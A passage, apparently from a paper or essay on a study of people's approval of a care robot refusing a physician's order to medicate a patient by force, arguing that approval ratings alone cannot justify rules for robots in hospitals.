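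The classification fits worst where it lets a physician overrule an ethical refusal, because the robot would then medicate the patient by force. It fits better when an AI gives the order. An AI physician can't accept liability in any ordinary sense, so it couldn't meet the conditions for overruling the robot. Consistent with this, people approved somewhat more of disobedience when the physician was an AI.

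A rule that matches people's judgements isn't necessarily right, because approval changed with details that no rule should depend on, such as a death that the nurse could not have foreseen. Finnish students even approved of the human nurse more when she used force, but that doesn't justify nurses using force more often. A rule also has to cover patients who need the drug, which the patient in the story did not.

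The people who gave the ratings were also not the patients whom a nurse would hold down. A right to refuse treatment protects patients whose choices other people find foolish, so its limits can't depend on how many people approve. A rule for robots needs legal authority, evidence that it works safely, and reasons that someone could give to the patient it affects. A hospital can still use approval ratings to learn what it will have to explain. For example, a robot that reports a missed dose may be following a good rule, but a patient who didn't expect the report may feel betrayed.
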